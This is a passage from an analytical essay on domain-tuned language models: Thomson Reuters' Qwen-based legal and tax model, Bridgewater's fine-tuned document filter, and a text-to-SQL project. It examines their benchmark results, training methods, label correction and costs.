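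Thomson Reuters claims that its training produces gains that "content access alone does not". The research reports in the table are a direct test of this, because every model could search the company's licensed databases. Thomson scored 1.6 points higher than Qwen on 53 legal questions and 3.7 points higher on 48 tax questions. The claim holds, but the gain in law is small, and Opus 4.8 beat Thomson on both sets with the same databases. Thomson's reports were more complete than Qwen's, but sources supported slightly fewer of their claims. The team emphasises a large improvement in factual support, from 0.71 to 0.83 in law, but 0.71 was the score after the value change, and Qwen had started at 0.85.

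### What the model forgot

The team describes its method as "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem". The general average rose by 3.2 points, but by only 0.9 without the long-document category. The score in that category went from 53.0 to 75.3, and nearly all of the increase came with the value change, which had nothing to do with reading long documents. The much smaller Qwen model scored 73.8 on the same tests with no retraining, so 53.0 probably understates what the large model could do.

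The team concedes mild forgetting only in coding, where the score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Almost all of the fall came from Terminal-Bench, where Thomson completed about five fewer of the 89 tasks than Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models scored almost the same on the larger SWE-bench Pro.

The fall in factuality, from 76.2 to 73.7, may matter more to lawyers. Thomson was as good as Qwen at recalling facts and at noticing when documents contradicted each other, so the loss seems to come from questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, where the model should reply "unknown". But Qwen scored only about 71.6 on factuality in another experiment in the same report. If two runs of one model can differ by more than four points, a fall of 2.5 isn't firm evidence of forgetting.

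A clearer loss is in a test that the team counts under safety. The user asks for a paragraph of legal argument based on a case that a court has since overruled, and the model should refuse or explain the problem. The team publishes only the average of this test and another, but it gives the other score separately, so this one can be calculated. Qwen responded correctly about 81% of the time, Thomson about 63% and Opus 4.8 about 99%. With 1,616 prompts, chance can't explain the difference between Qwen and Thomson.

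Most of the damage occurred during the value change. The overruled-case score dropped to about 33% at that stage, and later training recovered more than half of the loss. Factuality also partly recovered, while coding fell by one more point. The legal training therefore caused little forgetting, as the team had hoped. But the finished model, which customers use, is still more willing than Qwen to argue from overruled cases.

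### The blind comparison by lawyers

Thomson Reuters also had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson with five general models. The editors wrote 3,035 requests like those they would make at work, and for each one they saw two answers without knowing which system wrote each.

| Opponent | Legal: Thomson preferred | Legal: opponent preferred | General: Thomson preferred | General: opponent preferred |
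|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

The editors clearly preferred Thomson on legal requests. They rated its answers 5 to 10 points more complete than the other systems', but about equally sound in law. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the others searched the web. The study therefore compares products, as the researchers acknowledge, and doesn't show what the training contributed.

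Comparisons with stripped-down versions of Thomson make the result harder to interpret. On legal requests, the editors preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, which suggests that the legal databases matter a lot. But they were almost evenly split, 41% to 40%, between the full system and the model with no tools. Perhaps news search led the model to rely on poor sources for legal questions. Or the editors may have judged mainly how complete an answer seemed without checking its citations, in which case their preferences are weak evidence about the databases. Testing Qwen with the same legal databases would have helped separate these explanations.

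### Tests by outsiders

Vals AI ran Thomson on its Legal Research Bench, where every model searches free sources. Thomson scored 73.4% with partial credit, 12 points below Claude Opus 4.8's score in Vals AI's earlier results. The runs may not match exactly, but so wide a gap is hard to reconcile with Thomson Reuters' own legal average, on which the two models tied. The free sources may have put Thomson at a disadvantage, since it was trained with Thomson Reuters' tools.

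The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* repeats comments from the company's announcement by two academics who tried the model before the launch. Jonathan Choi of Washington University put questions from a corporate tax class to Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude. All three answered correctly, but Choi preferred Thomson's answers because they linked to treatises. Samuel Dahan, who directs legal AI labs at Queen's and Cornell, found Thomson's citations "generally competitive" with those of leading models. These are small, informal tests, and the company chose which comments to publish.

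Thomson Reuters makes a stronger claim for Thomson in its marketing than in its technical report. Its product page gives the model a score of 0.352 (35.2%) on the hard legal questions in PRBench, ahead of every frontier model tested. The technical report gives it 31.6%, against 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The higher figure may come from a later version or a different setup.

### What the project cost

The final training run took about 88,000 GPU-hours over three weeks, and the team estimates that it cost under $450,000. The run used almost twice as much computing as BloombergGPT, for about a sixth of the estimated cost. Reinforcement learning, including the judge models, accounted for 57% of the GPU-hours and mid-training for 41%.

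The whole programme cost about $40 million, roughly 90 times as much. That total covers staff, experts, outside partners and experiments, most of which were run before the three months in which the team developed this version. The press often reports the total as the cost of training the model.

The $450,000 figure applies to a company that already has the method, the data and the tests, and wants to repeat the run on a newer base model. A law firm starting from nothing should expect a bill closer to the larger figure, although the published method would spare it some of the research. It would also need something like Westlaw to train on and lawyers to write the tests. Thomson Reuters' experts prepared more than 11,000 test items. The firm can't adopt the small version instead, because Thomson Reuters released it only for academic and non-commercial use.

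A smaller firm could instead have an open model use more computation on each question. The team tried a method in which the model writes three answers and then combines them into a fourth. On four groups of tests, this raised untrained Qwen's average from 65.1 to 71.2, close to the 71.9 that Thomson achieved with a single answer. The method costs about four times as much per question, so whether training saves money depends on the number of questions. If a single answer costs 10 cents, the method adds 30 cents per question. Training that costs $450,000 would then pay for itself after 1.5 million questions, and training that costs $40 million would do so after 133 million. Few law firms will reach even 1.5 million questions soon, but Thomson Reuters made about 146 million requests to language models in the months after April 2026.

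### The case for owning the model

Running costs are one of the company's main reasons for having its own model. Document review can mean running the same questions on thousands of files, and a frontier developer charges for every token. Having its own model also lets Thomson Reuters decide when the model changes, which values it follows and where confidential text goes. The company can train on content it would never hand to a competitor, and it has used less than 10% of that content so far. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE that the company isn't trying to compete with the largest AI labs in every field.

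The company's ownership is only partial, however. It had no control over Qwen's original training data or network design, and it still needs scarce Nvidia chips. It also relied on other developers' models to write training text and grade answers, though it hopes to replace the graders with its own.

The researchers argue that Qwen's contribution will shrink if each new Thomson model builds on the last, but they concede that errors might accumulate until they have to start again from another open model. So far, Thomson Reuters has instead changed the underlying model many times, and it plans to keep doing so as open models improve. It therefore depends on other companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models.

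## Bridgewater: teaching a model one firm's judgement

The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has also trained a Qwen model, but to sort documents the way its own investors would. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the tuned model was right 84.7% of the time on six filtering tasks, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model. The researchers work at AIA Labs, Bridgewater's AI group. They used Tinker, a training service sold by their partner Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

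### Six filtering tasks

Investors receive far more news, research and email than they can read closely, so Su and colleagues wanted a model to pick out what deserves attention. In three of the tasks, the model answers yes or no:

- Is this financial article relevant to a senior investment professional?
- Does this central bank document signal where interest rates are heading?
- Does this research document help to answer an investor's question?

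The other three are about boilerplate, the standard text that recurs from one issue of a document to the next. The model has to find where the boilerplate begins in a document and in an email. It also has to decide whether a research document contains any new analysis or is all boilerplate, and identify the last page of any new analysis.

Two stories from the *Financial Times* illustrate the first task. One has the headline "Trump insists Greenland is his". The other reports that US stocks closed sharply lower after Trump threatened new tariffs on China, with the S&P 500 having its biggest one-day fall since April. Both stories involve geopolitics and finance, so a filter based only on topic would treat them alike. Bridgewater's investors marked the tariff story as relevant. They marked the Greenland story as irrelevant because, in context, readers were unlikely to take the claim seriously.

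This pair is probably easier than most, since the tariff headline mentions the effect on the market. A harder case is an article about a small company's first sale of shares. The article is plainly about finance, but the event is too small to interest Bridgewater, which bets on whole economies.

### What prompts and training added

Su and colleagues first gave each frontier model a prompt that only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed the article task to use three labels (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, irrelevant), which gave the models a suitable label for the small share sale. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six tasks, counting the investors' labels as correct.

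| Model | Task stated only | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, fine-tuned | – | 84.7% |

A random guess at the exact point where boilerplate starts would almost always be wrong, so Su and colleagues are unfair to the models when they liken the first column to a coin flip.

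Automatic methods for improving prompts added nothing to what the experts had written. GPT-5.5 therefore stayed just short of 80%, the accuracy that Bridgewater's investors expect from a system they could trust every day. The tuned model passed that mark, and its advantage looks larger when expressed as errors:

$$\frac{(100 - 78.2) - (100 - 84.7)}{100 - 78.2} = \frac{21.8 - 15.3}{21.8} \approx 29.8\%$$

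On 1,000 documents split equally among the tasks, GPT-5.5 would make 218 mistakes and the tuned model 153. The tuned model also cost 13.8 times less per task to run because it is much smaller.

### Cleaning the labels

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff weren't investment experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning they found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the team used a model to choose which ones they should see:

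1. Train a model on the vendors' labels.
2. Have it label the same documents again.
3. Send the investors every document on which the model and the original label disagree.
4. Train the final model on the corrected set.

If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the document is probably difficult or the label is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, 150 because a labeller was careless and 50 because the labellers all marked small share sales as interesting. The model might disagree with 120 of the careless labels and 60 correct ones. The investors would then read 180 documents instead of 1,000 and reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 8%.

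But the method would probably miss the 50 labels on share sales, because the model would have learned the labellers' mistake and would give the same labels. It catches random errors much better than consistent ones. Su and colleagues evaluated the final model on separate documents, so any errors left in the training set should have lowered its score.

### The training recipe

The team then trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning, starting with the method DeepSeek had used, which compares several attempts at the same question. The model improved a lot but stayed below 80% until the team made three changes.

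The first was the order of the training data. Each batch contained documents from a single task, and the software cycled through the tasks from batch to batch. This worked better than mixing all six tasks in a batch or finishing one task before starting the next. Su and colleagues don't explain why, but the tasks in a mixed batch may pull the parameters in different directions.

The second change was a loss function called CISPO. Like the method Harvey used for Tenet, it corrects for attempts that an earlier version of the model wrote, but it calculates a separate correction for each token *t* and keeps it between two limits:

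$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{P_{\text{current}}(t)}{P_{\text{earlier}}(t)},\; 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right)$$

If a token has become three times as probable and the upper limit is 1.2, it gets a weight of 1.2 instead of 3. This stops a few unusual tokens from dominating an update. The team calls the clipping asymmetric because the two limits can be at different distances from 1.

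The third change was on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model restrains the one being trained. The student writes its own answers and loses reward if they become much more probable under its own parameters than under the teacher's. A common form of the penalty is

$$A' = A - \beta \ln \frac{P_{\text{student}}(y)}{P_{\text{teacher}}(y)}$$

where *A* is the advantage that answer *y* earned on the task. With β at 0.1, an answer that is twice as probable under the student loses about 0.07. The teacher here was an earlier version of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version replaced it, but only if accuracy on separate validation documents had reached a new high.

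To measure what each part contributed, Su and colleagues also ran the final recipe with one component removed at a time.

| Part of the recipe | Alternative | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One task per batch, in turn | All tasks mixed in each batch | 12.1% |
| CISPO with asymmetric limits | Standard importance-sampling loss | 10.1% |
| Teacher replaced as the model improves | Original Qwen as a fixed teacher | 3.1% |

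These gains can't be added together, because each one depends on the rest of the training method. But removing either of the first two from the final score of 84.7% would leave the model behind GPT-5.5, whether the figures are percentage points or relative improvements, so good labels alone were not enough to beat it. A firm with the same labels and a less careful training method could easily have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't work.

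### Does the judgement resist description?

Su and colleagues argue that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words. Bridgewater's investors found the tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. A fine-tuned model learns from the decisions themselves, so nobody has to explain them. If this is right, it supports the idea that a profession's judgement is partly a skill acquired by practice, which a document can't replace.

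However, the scores suggest that most of the judgement could be put into words. Expert prompts raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 29.7 points, and the tuned model was another 6.5 points ahead. Written instructions therefore closed about 82% of the gap between GPT-5.5's starting score and the tuned model's. Judgement that can't be put into words can explain at most the remaining 18%, and some of that could have other causes.

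One such cause is that a prompt can contain examples as well as rules. Bridgewater could add similar labelled documents to each prompt, as Medprompt did with solved exam questions, without any investor having to explain anything. Su and colleagues don't report testing this, although some automatic prompt methods select examples.

Bridgewater's own history also suggests that investors can describe much of what they do. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the founder, Ray Dalio, required staff to write down the reasons for each trade. The firm has turned nearly 50 years of these rules into a system that both people and software can read. Hundreds of its investors use its research assistant, Pat, every day. Pat gets its reliability from a harness that plans before it acts and checks its code. Deciding which emails to skip may be harder to describe than a bond trade, or perhaps nobody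 had thought it worth writing down.

### Other explanations for the result

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* offers a simpler explanation, that the right answers were never public. An investor who picks small companies would want to read about the share sale that Bridgewater's investors skip. A model that marks the sale as interesting has reasoned well enough about finance but lacks information about what Bridgewater's investors want. Bridgewater's own version of the article comes close to this explanation when it credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". More financial pretraining, as in BloombergGPT, wouldn't have supplied those labels. GPT-4 probably had the same problem in 2023 with the labelling conventions for names in financial agreements.

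Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen but only prompted the frontier models. A frontier model trained on the same labels might have beaten Qwen. Few buyers could try this, since the leading developers have withdrawn many of their fine-tuning products, according to an article on small models that O'Reilly republished in 2026. The comparison therefore reflects a realistic choice between products, but it doesn't show that a smaller open-weight model learns this kind of judgement better.

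Both organisations also gain from a favourable result. Thinking Machines sells the training service, and Bridgewater can tell clients it has something its rivals lack. They ran the evaluation themselves on documents that outsiders don't have. Bridgewater says its models show similar advantages on many other internal tasks, but it chose which six to publish. Su and colleagues don't give the number of test documents or how often two investors agree. The tuned model is already as good as a colleague if investors agree on only about 85% of documents, but it falls well short if they agree on 98%.

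Newer general models may have closed the gap. Su and colleagues argue that progress on these tasks is slow, noting that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 but was only slightly more accurate. Their own table is less clear. Claude Opus gained 0.8 points between February and late May, and at that rate it would take more than two more years to reach 84.7%. GPT gained 2.4 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate it would have reached that score by September. Neither trend is reliable, since each rests on only two scores. The published comparison also stops at models from May.

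### A public task with a checkable answer

Daniel Kang, one of the Bridgewater researchers, also worked on a project that applied a similar approach to a task that doesn't depend on private preferences. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn plain questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL is common on the web, and a program can check an answer by running the query and comparing the result with that of a reference query. Most of the team is at the University of Illinois. Bridgewater sponsored the research and Thinking Machines again took part, but the team published its code and data, so others can check the work.

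Wrong labels were again the main obstacle. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) report that experts checked about 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a public benchmark, and found errors in 61% of them. For example, one question was about tweets with more than 1,000 likes, but its reference query counted those with more than 10.

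The experts checked every example, and a second expert verified each correction. An AI reviewer also looked for errors, and 90.6% of its flags were correct, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. Bridgewater's cheaper method, which sends experts only the disputed documents, could have a similar weakness. A model trained on the uncorrected SQL examples removed duplicates properly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it, because it had learned the labellers' habit of leaving them in. If such a model were used to find disputes, its answers would match the faulty labels, so an expert would never see them.

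The team trained Kimi K2.6 and tested it on 498 questions with corrected reference queries. The first two scores below are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Version of Kimi K2.6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | about 81% |
| Trained on uncorrected examples | about 74% |
| Trained on corrected examples | 88.6% |
| The same, with a better reward | 91.4% |
| The same, with a vote among 16 answers | 93.0% |

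Training on the uncorrected examples made the model worse than no training, even though there were 3.8 times as many. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that their own model costs 12% to 15% as much. Their claim that it exceeds human accuracy, which is 92.96%, is poorly supported, because the human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions and a lead of a hundredth of a point is negligible on a test of 498 questions.

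The better reward dealt with two faults in the usual one. About a third of the queries that the usual reward credited were wrong but happened to give the right result on the sample database. One such query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, but its result was still right because each order in the sample contained a single item. The better reward gave less credit when a separate program found that a query could fail on other data.

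The model also ignored definitions in its instructions. For one question, the instructions defined "sodium-free" as containing no sodium, but the model counted every recipe with less than 5 units. In a pilot test, 8 of 33 failures were of this kind. The team then made the model restate each definition and check its query against it, with a penalty if it didn't. The number fell to 1 of 23. This suggests that prompts might also fall short at Bridgewater because the model may apply its usual interpretation of a rule even when an expert has described the rule well.

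A tuned model can therefore beat frontier models without secret answers. But some of this lead may come from learning conventions. Members of the same group had corrected both the training examples and the test questions, and in both they made choices about ties, duplicates and missing values. Frontier models had no training on these choices. Zhu and Choi found that 69% of the tuned model's remaining failures came from ambiguous questions, where its answer was a valid reading that differed from the reference.

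Results on Spider2, a harder benchmark that the group hadn't corrected, are some evidence of a broader skill. A Qwen model trained on the corrected examples scored 12 to 14 points higher there than one trained on the originals. Since the original examples had made Kimi worse, the gain over a Qwen trained on neither set may be smaller.

### How much a cheaper model saves

A 13.8-fold reduction in running costs saves about 93% of what a firm pays for each document, but the firm has to pay for labels and training first. If these cost *F*, and a frontier model costs *c* per document, the tuned model pays for itself after *N* documents:

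$$N = \frac{F}{c\,(1 - 1/13.8)}$$

Su and colleagues don't give the cost of their labels or training. With invented values of $200,000 for *F* and 2 cents for *c*, the firm would have to process about 10.8 million documents to break even. A large fund that filters every article, report and email might process that many, but a small one wouldn't.

Better accuracy could be worth far more than lower running costs. If each mistake wastes one minute of an investor's time, at $300 an hour, the tuned model saves $325 per 1,000 documents by making 65 fewer mistakes, and about $19 by being cheaper to run. The firm would then recover its $200,000 after about 580,000 documents. If a newer general model matched its accuracy, only the saving on running costs would remain, and price cuts by developers would shrink that too.

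A firm can quickly spend such savings by generating several answers to each question. With the text-to-SQL model, a single answer costs $0.035, while a vote among 16 answers costs $0.56 and raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. That gain may be worth the extra cost for a financial report but not for a casual question.

### Tuning for one firm or for a profession

General models have repeatedly overtaken models built for a whole profession. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) write in the *Financial Times* that specialised models said to match the best general models have usually matched the previous generation. Their example is the Kimi model that Fireworks AI tuned for Harvey's legal benchmark. Only days before the results came out, Anthropic released a new Claude Opus that retook the lead.

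They argue that the advantage from tuning a model for a single firm may last longer. Much of what a profession knows is in public text, and AI developers already hire lawyers and doctors to supply the rest. They can't get the private decisions of Bridgewater's investors this way. By the same reasoning, the text-to-SQL lead is more fragile, because any developer can now train on the corrected examples.

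The argument is plausible, but it applies better to the labels than to the tuned model. A firm can use the same labelled decisions to train a newer open-weight model, put examples in a frontier model's prompt or test whether it still needs its own model. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the article, mentions retrieval as an alternative to tuning but describes it as more of an add-on. Retrieval may suit a firm whose preferences change often, because the firm can replace an old example without retraining a model. If the Greenland claim had led to tariffs, for instance, Bridgewater's investors would have wanted to read the next story about it.

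Bridgewater also has to pay for its own labels and keep them up to date, whereas Thomson Reuters, which tunes its model for a whole profession, can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Bridgewater needs the cooperation of the investors it employs, too. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor ask whether employees will want to teach a model what took them decades to learn if their employer might then dismiss them. Bridgewater's investors have some reason to worry, since AIA Labs says it is building an "artificial investor" to match or exceed human experts in everything they do.

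Some companies may accept these costs for the sake of independence. Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* reports that he calls a company's ability to put its unwritten knowledge into models it controls "firm sovereignty". Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen* reports that the insurer Travelers has announced its own model for underwriting. A company is not fully independent if its base model comes from abroad, as Bridgewater's does from China. Foreign companies that rely on American models also face a political risk, because the United States briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models.

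### Better prompts and routing

A firm can also cut its costs without training a model. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model tested on a banking benchmark, because the same prompt can cause different mistakes in different models. One version also routed difficult cases to a larger model. The 7% in the title is a 14-fold saving, about the same as Bridgewater's, but the method matched a frontier model rather than beating one as Bridgewater's did. The 7% figure also leaves out the developers' time, and the method requires some way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

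Routing can also improve accuracy, because different models fail on different questions. Switchcraft, a router from Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, chooses a model for each query. On test queries similar to those used to develop it, it answered 78.3% correctly, 2.6 points more than the best single model, and cut costs by 59%. It also rejected 9% of the queries, including 57% of those that none of the models could have answered.

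The O'Reilly article adds that general models are especially useful while a company is still working out what it needs. Bridgewater's project roughly followed this approach, starting with general models. Its experts learned from the frontier models' mistakes that the article task needed three labels, and the team turned to training only when better prompts stopped helping.

Routing hard cases to a larger model works when the larger model is more likely to be right. On Bridgewater's documents the larger models were less accurate than the tuned model, so it would be better to send the tuned model's doubtful cases to an investor. Suppose it flagged the 100 documents out of 1,000 where its confidence was lowest, and these contained 60 of its 153 mistakes. If investors labelled all 100 correctly, accuracy would rise from 84.7% to 90.7%, and the corrected documents could go into the next round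 of training.
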